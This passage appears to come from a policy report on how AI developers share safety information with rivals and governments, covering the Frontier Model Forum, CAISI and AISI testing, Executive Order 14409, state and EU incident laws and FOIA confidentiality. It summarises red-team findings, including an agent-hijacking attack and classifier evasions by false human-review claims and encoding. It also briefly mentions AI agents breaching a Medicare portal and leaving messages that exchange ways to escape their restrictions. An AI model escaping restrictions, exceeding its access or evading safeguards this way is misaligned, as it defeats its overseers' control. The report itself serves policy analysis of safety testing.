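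The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 covers both kinds of information. Its signatories are the Forum's members, which in mid-2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, and the information must fall into one of three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Jailbreaks belong here, as does data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from.
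- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

Sharing the last category carries the risk described in the race models. The Forum limits it to dangerous abilities, so members have no reason under the agreement to discuss how well their models write or do office work. But dangerous abilities often come from general ones, so a company that reports a jump in its model's hacking skill has probably also told its rivals something about how well the model programs.

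A recipient may use what it learns for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in its May 2026 brief:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change how it trains models for safety, for example by generating training data to fix known gaps |
| Incident response | Prepare plans and countermeasures for particular threats |
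| Model evaluations | Design safety tests and red-teaming exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, unauthorized access and odd behavior |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

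Several of these entries also limit the use to safety or security. The limit is sensible, but a company's purpose is hard to check from outside. Training data that makes a model harder to trick also makes it easier to sell to customers such as banks. Engineers who have read about a rival's defenses can't forget them when they work on ordinary products.

Before the agreement was in place, the Frontier Model Forum tested briefings based on material its members were publishing anyway. The Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that, since the agreement, members had shared information in all the agreed categories, including improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the shared material to write guidance and build test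 datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or harmful ends. In May, it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

If this is right, the members have done better than Gordon and colleagues' model predicts for firms that choose how much to share. They deal with one another repeatedly, and they may fear that one company's disaster would hurt them all. But the Forum has not reported how much each member shared, how soon it did so or which improvements followed. It could have made the same announcements if one member had shared a lot and the other five had shared little.

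The Forum has not published the agreement. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. Outsiders cannot tell whether a member that contributes nothing still receives everything, or what happens to one that breaks the use limits. The Forum could publish these terms, which would show whether the agreement deals with free riding, without revealing any jailbreaks.

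### What antitrust law lets rivals discuss

Antitrust law mainly targets agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or otherwise restrain competition. Exchanging information about a jailbreak is very different from making such an agreement, but discussing future prices, customers or release dates is much closer, even at a safety meeting.

Gal-Or and Ghose's model shows why it matters whether firms cooperate only on security or also fix prices. With one set of round numbers, two firms that cooperate on security but set prices separately each charge $4 and sell 8 units. If they also fix prices, each charges $6 and sells 6 units. Gal-Or and Ghose want governments to let firms coordinate on security, because firms left to themselves share too little, but they also want the law to prevent collusion on price.

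Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from testing safety jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when the public would clearly benefit. The Frontier Model Forum says it built its legal and technical systems to comply with antitrust law. Its executive director still asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a congressional subcommittee in June. Companies have an interest in broad permission, but legal uncertainty can also lead cautious lawyers to block harmless warnings.

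The hardest cases are those in which companies agree on how to act, as well as sharing information. Suppose several developers learn of a serious danger and agree to delay their next models until they have fixed it. This might be safest, but it is also an agreement between competitors to hold back products. Stafford and Trager's bargain would raise the same legal problem if it were between companies instead of states, because the laggard would be promising not to compete for the biggest prize. A company that hears a warning and decides by itself to delay is in a much safer legal position.

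### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together through the Forum against Chinese developers that copy their models, according to Autokaam's *3 AI Giants Guts China's Shortcut to Frontier Models*. These developers use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distillation has many legitimate uses, and companies often distill their own models. The dispute is about developers that collect a rival's answers on a large scale against its terms of service.

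Meserole presented this to Congress as a safety problem. The student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copier releases the student openly, anyone can use it. He also argued that foreign rivals could use copying to speed up their AI development, and that hackers linked to their governments could use the results against the United States.

The companies would have a strong reason to stop copying even if copying were perfectly safe. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says a student model may reach 80% to 90% of the teacher model's performance with much less computing power, which lowers costs and speeds up price competition. Customers generally like lower prices, and Autokaam even calls the companies a "de facto cartel", but nothing in these accounts suggests that they discussed prices.

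Large-scale copying arguably fits the agreement's category of threats, especially if the copier uses fake accounts to gain access. The limits on using shared information also allow members to improve their detection of unauthorized access. But sharing warnings about copying may not serve safety in every case. The safety argument is strong when the resulting model could help with cyberattacks or weapons and the copier plans to release it without safeguards. It is weak when the copier wants a cheap model for customer service. If members shared the same warnings about a careful American startup, it would be hard to deny that they had a commercial motive.

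The antitrust risk also depends on what companies do with the warnings. A company that receives a description of suspicious accounts and decides for itself whether to block them is protecting its own service. If companies agreed to refuse a particular customer, they would be much closer to the conduct that antitrust law restricts. Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, which suggests that the Forum isn't sure what the law allows.

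In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader that knows its lead is small takes more risks. Copying narrows that lead, so preventing it could give the leading companies more time to be careful. It would also increase their profits, and the Forum's agreement, as far as the Forum has described it, does not oblige them to spend the extra time or money on safety.

### Telling rivals about the biology jailbreak

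The developer that has found a way around its biology safeguards can share it with the other Forum members under the agreement, because the Forum lists jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. The recipients may use the method to test their models, strengthen their filters and generate training data that teaches a model to refuse. Under the use limits, they may not use it in a sales pitch about the developer's weak defenses.

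A rival that receives the jailbreak and a few examples of requests that worked can test its own safeguards without learning how good the developer's model is at biology. If the model has become much better at planning experiments, that may deserve a separate warning, since other companies' next models may soon improve in the same way. The developer should weigh the value of that warning against what it would reveal about the developer's lead. The developer also has a commercial reason to keep its best fix to itself, particularly if the fix is cheap to run, although sharing it would protect the most people.

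Each recipient should decide for itself whether to restrict its model while working on a fix. The developer can explain why it has restricted its own model, but it would need legal advice before asking recipients to promise to do the same.

Sharing with companies outside the Forum, such as xAI, is harder. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, but until it does, the developer has to make its own arrangement with each outside company. It could ask for a confidentiality agreement that includes limits on how the information is used, and send a warning without details while the two companies negotiate.

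## What governments receive, by agreement and by law

A company that warns a rival about a jailbreak can hope for a warning in return. Governments have few such warnings to trade, but they can offer expert testers, contracts and classified intelligence in exchange for information, and they can pass laws requiring companies to disclose it. How much they learn depends a good deal on what happens to a company that refuses.

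Sharing with a government is voluntary if a company that refuses loses only the benefits of cooperating, such as free testing by experts. It is voluntary with benefits or pressure attached if no law requires it, but the company's decision may affect how the government treats it in other matters, such as contracts. It is compulsory if a law requires it and penalizes companies that refuse.

### Testing by agreement

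The US Commerce Department's testing center signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST, its parent agency, said the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The center was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name PBS News uses.

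In May 2026 the center, then still called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet available to the public. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Evaluators from other parts of government may join the tests, so other agencies will probably learn about a company's models too.

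The best public evidence of what this access achieves comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025. In July 2025, CAISI had looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

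The UK's AISI spent longer on OpenAI's biology safeguards. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, with roughly weekly meetings from May to August. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the weaknesses were in OpenAI's product configurations, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that AISI could keep trying attacks that would have got an ordinary user banned. This made the testing faster but less realistic. OpenAI says that by the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Attacks that got past all of them were still possible, but developing one set off so many alarms that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

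Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that the testers received a list of known vulnerabilities and direct access to the scores from its classifiers, the filters that detect jailbreaks, so they could see how close each attempt came to succeeding. One successful attack added a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, a weakness Anthropic then patched. Another disguised harmful exchanges in a code that the filters missed, so Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that code.

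The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which flaws to describe, so the accounts can't show how many weaknesses the testers missed or the companies left unfixed. But they are specific enough to be convincing evidence that access is valuable. A tester who could see only the finished product would have had to search for many of these flaws without knowing where to look.

A company can also withdraw this access, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it kept its Claude Mythos 5.1 model out of AISI's pre-release testing. AISI's arrangement with Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could refuse the testing and proceed without it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI could still find problems later, but it would miss the period before launch when the company can change the model's safeguards.

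Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the new US framework for testing frontier models stops American companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. If it does, access for Britain's AISI depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

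1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
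3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days precede the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). The order sets no waiting period between the trusted-partner and public releases.

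The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, because the benchmark is classified. Tillipman points out that the order does not require the NSA's director to wait for a developer's request, so the government could designate a model that its developer never volunteered.

The order also says that access should come with confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insiders, protection of intellectual property, limits on use, and nondisclosure. These protections match AI companies' worries about any recipient, but the order doesn't define the protections. For example, it leaves open whether the NSA, which spies on foreign computer systems, could use a model it is testing to look for ways into those systems. A developer would want a written limit covering that use.

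Such details presumably belong in the framework that officials negotiated with the companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials had finished it by the August deadline, but the White House had still not published it by mid-October. The order itself creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

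Another part of the order sets up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which AI models are increasingly good at finding. The Treasury leads it, and AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms that reported flaws are real, and decides which repairs are most urgent. In return, participants can learn about flaws that others have found. Ropes & Gray cautions that someone could later subpoena the vulnerability data.

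The order bars officials from using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory system of licenses or permits, but it doesn't take away powers they have under other laws, including those on exports and government purchasing.

### Is the US framework compulsory in practice?

The government used one of those other powers ten days after the order. On June 12 it applied export controls, effective immediately, to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic made four commitments on working with the government, and GovConWire lists pre-release access and evaluation first.

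When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, the White House asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied and told the government who the partners were. Around the same time, the White House was pressing Meta to join the other large developers in submitting models for review (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

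Critics concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every developer. It notes that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch in July, as a licensing office would. The Center regularly opposes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, from the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

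The events support only part of this argument. The export controls don't show that the government punishes companies for staying out of the framework, because the framework did not exist yet. Anthropic had also praised the order and had been letting government testers examine its models for more than a year. According to GovConWire, The Verge reported that the government acted because it was worried about jailbreaks. The Center for American Progress itself acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate. OpenAI agreed to a request, and nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if it had refused.

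The controls show that the government can take a model off the market without warning. A developer that has seen this happen to a rival has a strong reason to keep officials informed, even without an explicit threat. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million a week from a new model, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the government will block it for three weeks if officials learn about its hacking capabilities only after launch. The expected loss is $30 million. Giving the NSA a month with the model may cost less than that, particularly if the developer can do other work on the model in the meantime.

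Government purchasing could apply steadier pressure. Tillipman describes three ways it could turn the framework into a requirement. Congress could make participation a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. The White House could impose a similar condition through purchasing rules, as it has done with its "unbiased AI" principles. The Department of Energy treats compliance with those principles as material to winning a contract and getting paid. Finally, an individual agency could favor companies that have taken part.

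The last of these needs no new law or regulation. For example, an agency might score bids out of 100 and give 10 points to models that have been through the government's tests. A company that refuses to take part breaks no rule, but to outscore rivals that did, it has to beat them by more than 10 points on the remaining criteria combined. A contractor that uses the company's model in its own product may then demand that the company take part, even if the company doesn't sell to the government directly.

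Tillipman's best precedent for a voluntary standard becoming a requirement is FedRAMP, the US program for checking the security of cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to them, and was later written into law by Congress. But FedRAMP's requirements were public, and a company that loses a contract because of a secret benchmark would find it much harder to challenge the decision.

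In a more sympathetic reading, published in Just Security, the order rejects an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI but builds the measuring tools that a proper review system would need. This reading is compatible with the critics' account, because a government that can measure dangerous capabilities is better able both to set clear rules and to make arbitrary demands that outsiders can't assess.

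For now, the framework is voluntary, with benefits or pressure attached. The pressure is strongest on a company that sells to the government and has a model with unusual hacking skill. The testing center's agreements began as simple cooperation, but they too increasingly come with benefits or pressure. If a major developer declined to take part in the framework, released a capable model anyway and kept its federal contracts, that would be good evidence that the framework is still voluntary.

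### What California, New York and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar design and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

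| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| What developers provide | Public safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | Public safety framework and incident reports | Full safety framework, a detailed report on each model, incident reports |
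| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What they may leave out | Trade secrets and security details, from published documents | Much the same as in California | Sensitive details from public summaries, but very little from the AI Office's copy |
| Confidentiality | Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from public-records requests | Much the same as in California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

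SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

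They must also tell the Office of Emergency Services about the dangers of models they use internally, which is valuable because outsiders otherwise know little about these models. But the law requires only a summary of the company's assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Because the company writes the summary, it can leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives some protection against a summary that omits the main problem.

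Incident reports have firmer deadlines. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. The law defines these incidents narrowly. The definition covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does at least a billion dollars of damage.

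OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably would not qualify. Nobody was hurt, and the agent took data but caused no damage near that scale. OpenAI reported the breach too late for California's or New York's deadline, but most likely neither would have applied. The messages that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki are a closer case, because the agents were exchanging ways to escape their restrictions. A lawyer could still argue that this didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely.

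The laws therefore give officials good information about disasters and much less about the smaller failures that might come before them. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more near misses, but the Office of Emergency Services would need staff who could tell which ones mattered.

How SB 53 works in practice is still partly undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats three choices as especially important: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report supports the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

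*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues more bluntly that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two assessments are compatible. California now requires companies to be truthful and has an office to receive their reports, but so far it relies much more on trust than on verification. Expertise is also scarce. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

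New York's law sets a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A company that takes six weeks to decide whether an odd event counts as an incident can still meet that deadline. Illinois has a similar framework, according to Singer and colleagues, and a developer may soon have to report one event to several states under slightly different rules. To limit this problem, California's law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting standard instead, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

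The EU asks for more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice makes these duties more specific. A company that has signed the Code gives the AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model covering its capabilities, the risks, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, but the public version can be shorter.

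The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the kind of harm. A company has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, rights or property. Reports written this quickly will contain mistakes, so the Code lets companies add to them later.

The AI Act is compulsory, and companies that break it can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

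A developer can't withdraw from a legal duty when it has bad news, as it could from a voluntary agreement. But California receives much less by law than the testing institutes do by agreement. California gets summaries and incident reports, whereas CAISI and AISI have received unprotected models and live classifier scores, and have met frequently with engineers. The EU gets fuller reports, but the company still writes them about itself. A law can order a company to hand over a report, but it can't easily make engineers spend a summer helping government testers attack their product. Governments that want deep technical access as well as reliable reporting will probably need both agreements and laws.

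### Reporting the biology jailbreak

The developer that has found a way around its own biology safeguards probably has no duty to tell California, because nobody has been hurt, nobody has stolen the model, and the model hasn't deceived anyone to escape monitoring. The developer would have to report the jailbreak only if somebody used it to cause a catastrophe, and by then the warning would be of little use. The situation in New York is probably similar.

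The EU is more likely to hear about an unused jailbreak. It isn't a serious incident under the Code either, but the developer's report to the AI Office will have relied on the safeguards it bypasses to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. If the jailbreak seriously undermines that argument, a signatory has to update the report. The AI Office could then learn of the weakness before anyone exploited it, though perhaps not quickly, since the developer would first need to work out how serious the weakness was.

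Executive Order 14409 wouldn't help much, because its benchmark measures cyber capabilities. The developer's best option in the United States or Britain is to use its agreement with CAISI or AISI, if it has one. Either institute could test whether the proposed fix works, as AISI did for OpenAI. Such disclosure is the most useful kind in the example, but neither American state law requires it.

### When the government supplies the secrets

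Sometimes the government has information that a company needs. An AI company wants to block questions from people trying to build nuclear weapons, but it can't easily tell a dangerous question from a student's, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, can tell the difference, but it doesn't see what people ask chatbots, and most users would not want it to.

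The NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier together to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Government experts wrote a list of warning signs that left out weapon designs and had a low enough secrecy level to share with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, so it didn't need to show the NNSA what its users had written.

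Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time in preliminary tests. It caught about 95% of the questions about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. A low false alarm rate is important because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. If the classifier flagged even 1% of a million harmless conversations, Anthropic would have 10,000 false alarms.

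Somebody designing a weapon would need to ask many dangerous questions, which makes missing 5% of them less worrying than it sounds. If each question had an independent 5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing three in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. Real attackers would do better, because they could reuse any wording that worked. The test conversations were also artificial, and people trying to avoid detection may write quite differently.

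Anthropic has since used the classifier on real conversations with Claude, and says the early results are good. Outsiders can't check whether the government's list contains the right warning signs, because publishing it would help people avoid them. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers. Each would still need to work with the NNSA, so this is one of the few cases where an AI company has to ask the government for safety information.

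## Confidentiality, and what it costs the public

Confidentiality limits whom the recipient of information may tell. It usually both protects the information and keeps it from people who could correct it, as with the secret warning signs on which the nuclear classifier is based.

A US agency can't keep a company's information secret just by promising to. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request a record from a federal agency, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. Journalists and the company's rivals can therefore request a test report that the company has given to an agency. Castellano (2022), in *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act*, advises companies to consider whether confidential information they give the government might become public.

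### How US law protects a company's secrets

Exemption 4 matters most to companies. It covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else and that is privileged or confidential.

According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the federal appeals court in Washington defines a trade secret narrowly, as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used to make something. In a 2001 case, the court held that an airbag's features and performance were facts about the finished product, so they weren't trade secrets. By the same reasoning, a method for training a model is probably a trade secret, but the model's score on a biology test probably isn't.

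The score can still be confidential commercial information, because courts read "commercial" broadly. The same court counted safety reports from a nonprofit run by nuclear power companies as commercial, since publishing them could hurt its members' business. In 1992 it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep the reports secret. A safety report that the Frontier Model Forum gave to an agency would be in much the same position.

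The Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in US freedom-of-information law in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in food stamps. The department released the stores' names and addresses but not the amounts. Many courts at the time protected such figures only if publishing them would probably cause "substantial competitive harm". The trial court expected some harm, but not that much, and ordered the department to release the figures. The Supreme Court rejected the harm requirement. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

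The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government must promise secrecy for a company's information to count as confidential under the Freedom of Information Act. The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* has agencies ask first whether the company keeps the information private and then whether the government promised secrecy. If the government said nothing either way, the company's own practice of keeping the information private is normally enough to make it confidential.

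Three justices objected to part of the ruling. Justice Breyer would have required genuine harm to the company's business, and argued that FOIA is supposed to let the public examine dealings between government and business, even when both would rather keep them private. A 2016 amendment to FOIA makes agencies identify a foreseeable harm before they withhold a record, but courts disagree about how strict this requirement is under Exemption 4.

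An exemption by itself only permits an agency to withhold a record. The Trade Secrets Act usually turns that permission into a duty, because it makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. Several other laws add protection for particular kinds of information:

| Protection | What it covers | How long it lasts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
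| Exemption 4 | Trade secrets and private commercial information from outside the government | As long as the information stays private | The agency's own findings, and anything the company has published |
| Trade Secrets Act | Much the same information | No fixed end | Disclosures that another law authorizes |
| Cooperative research agreement | A company's secrets, and results of the joint research | No fixed end for the company's secrets, up to five years for the results | Work outside the agreement |
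| Protected critical infrastructure information | Facts about the security of power grids, banks and similar systems that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security | No fixed end | Reports that a law requires, and dangers unrelated to infrastructure |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical signs of cyberattacks, and defenses against them | Indefinitely for what companies share while the law is in force, but the law has repeatedly neared expiry and once lapsed | Most facts about a model's behavior |
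| Classification | Information the government controls whose release would damage national security | Usually up to 25 years, with exceptions | Facts a company discovers and keeps to itself |

If government testers find a flaw in a company's model, Exemption 4 may not cover the finding because it didn't come from the company. Under a cooperative research agreement, the agency can protect such results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. NIST required the members of its AI Safety Institute consortium to sign such an agreement.

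Classification keeps information from more people than the other protections do. It can stop a company's own engineers from reading the government's findings about their model, unless they have security clearances. The classification rules issued in 2009 forbid officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Outsiders can rarely tell whether officials have followed those rules.

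### Requesting the biology jailbreak report

Suppose the developer that found a way around its own biology safeguards gives CAISSI a test report on the problem, and CAISSI promises to keep the report private. CAISSI then tests the developer's fix and writes up the results. A journalist hears about this and requests all the records.

CAISI has 20 working days to respond to a FOIA request, though agencies often take longer. It has to tell the developer about the request and let the developer object. It must then go through the documents piece by piece, because FOIA requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts.

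| Part of the documents | What the agency would probably do |
|---|---|
| The jailbreak method and the prompts that worked | Withhold them as confidential commercial information |
| How often the method succeeded | Withhold the figures if the developer has kept them private |
| A passage copied from the developer's published safety report | Release it |
| The agency's own test of the fix | Release it, unless the test is classified, a research agreement protects it or another exemption applies |
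| The developer's name | Hard to predict |

Whether the government can withhold a company's name is hard to predict because courts have ruled both ways on similar questions. The Department of Justice's guide cites a 2015 decision that let the government withhold the names of companies in a trial security program because naming them could affect their business. But in 2023 the appeals court in Washington held that the government hadn't adequately explained why some contractors' names were commercial. The court said the business consequences of naming them were not enough on their own.

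If the journalist is unhappy with the result, they can appeal within the agency and then sue. In the lawsuit, a judge decides afresh whether the exemptions apply. The developer can also sue to stop the agency from releasing too much.

The developer's secrets would probably still be protected. A university laboratory that discovered the same jailbreak might have more trouble keeping its report confidential, because Exemption 4 protects commercial information, and the guide cites a ruling that a noncommercial scientist's research design is not commercial. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous knowledge, so even if the jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, the agency could withhold the report only by classifying it or finding another law that covers it.

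### The case for secrecy and the case against

Companies can refuse to share most of what governments want to know, so a government that can't keep secrets will learn less. In a case about food stamp data, the Supreme Court presumed that the government had promised stores privacy to persuade them to join the program and supply their data. Nuclear companies gave their safety reports to the regulator on condition that it did not publish them.

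This is a good argument for some confidentiality, but it doesn't show that more is always better. Suppose a company values government testing at $2 million and would lose $20 million if its report became public. On average, it gains from sharing if the chance of release is below 10%. Cutting that chance from 15% to 5% persuades the company to share. Cutting it further to 1% benefits the company but brings in no more information, and the public may lose a good deal. A more cautious company might hold out for the 1%, and an agency can't easily tell which companies are bluffing.

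The main objection to secrecy is that it keeps the public from judging the company or the agency. A developer can announce that the government tested its model, but the public can't find out what the tests revealed. An agency that missed an obvious flaw looks the same from outside as one that found it and had it fixed. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the US framework for testing frontier models, applies this objection to government rules. Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and a company that doesn't get early access to a model can't find out why.

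### The halt to CAISI's publications

In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, links the order to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

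Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 26 asking that CAISI be able to publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) accepted that foreign governments might steal American technology or tamper with AI systems, and welcomed the NSA's involvement. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

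The DeepSeek reports are a useful test of the argument that secrecy encourages sharing. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so CAISI could evaluate them without asking the company to share anything in confidence. American developers kept giving CAISI access to their unreleased models while it was publishing these reports. Publication of this kind evidently didn't deter them, so the need for their cooperation is a poor reason to stop it.

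The fear of misuse is a better reason for confidentiality. A report that a free model is unusually good at hacking, or unusually easy to trick, helps criminals choose which model to download, but it also helps hospitals avoid installing that model. The balance depends on how much detail the report contains, so the fear of misuse is a stronger reason to remove dangerous details than to withhold reports altogether.

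### The framework nobody outside can read

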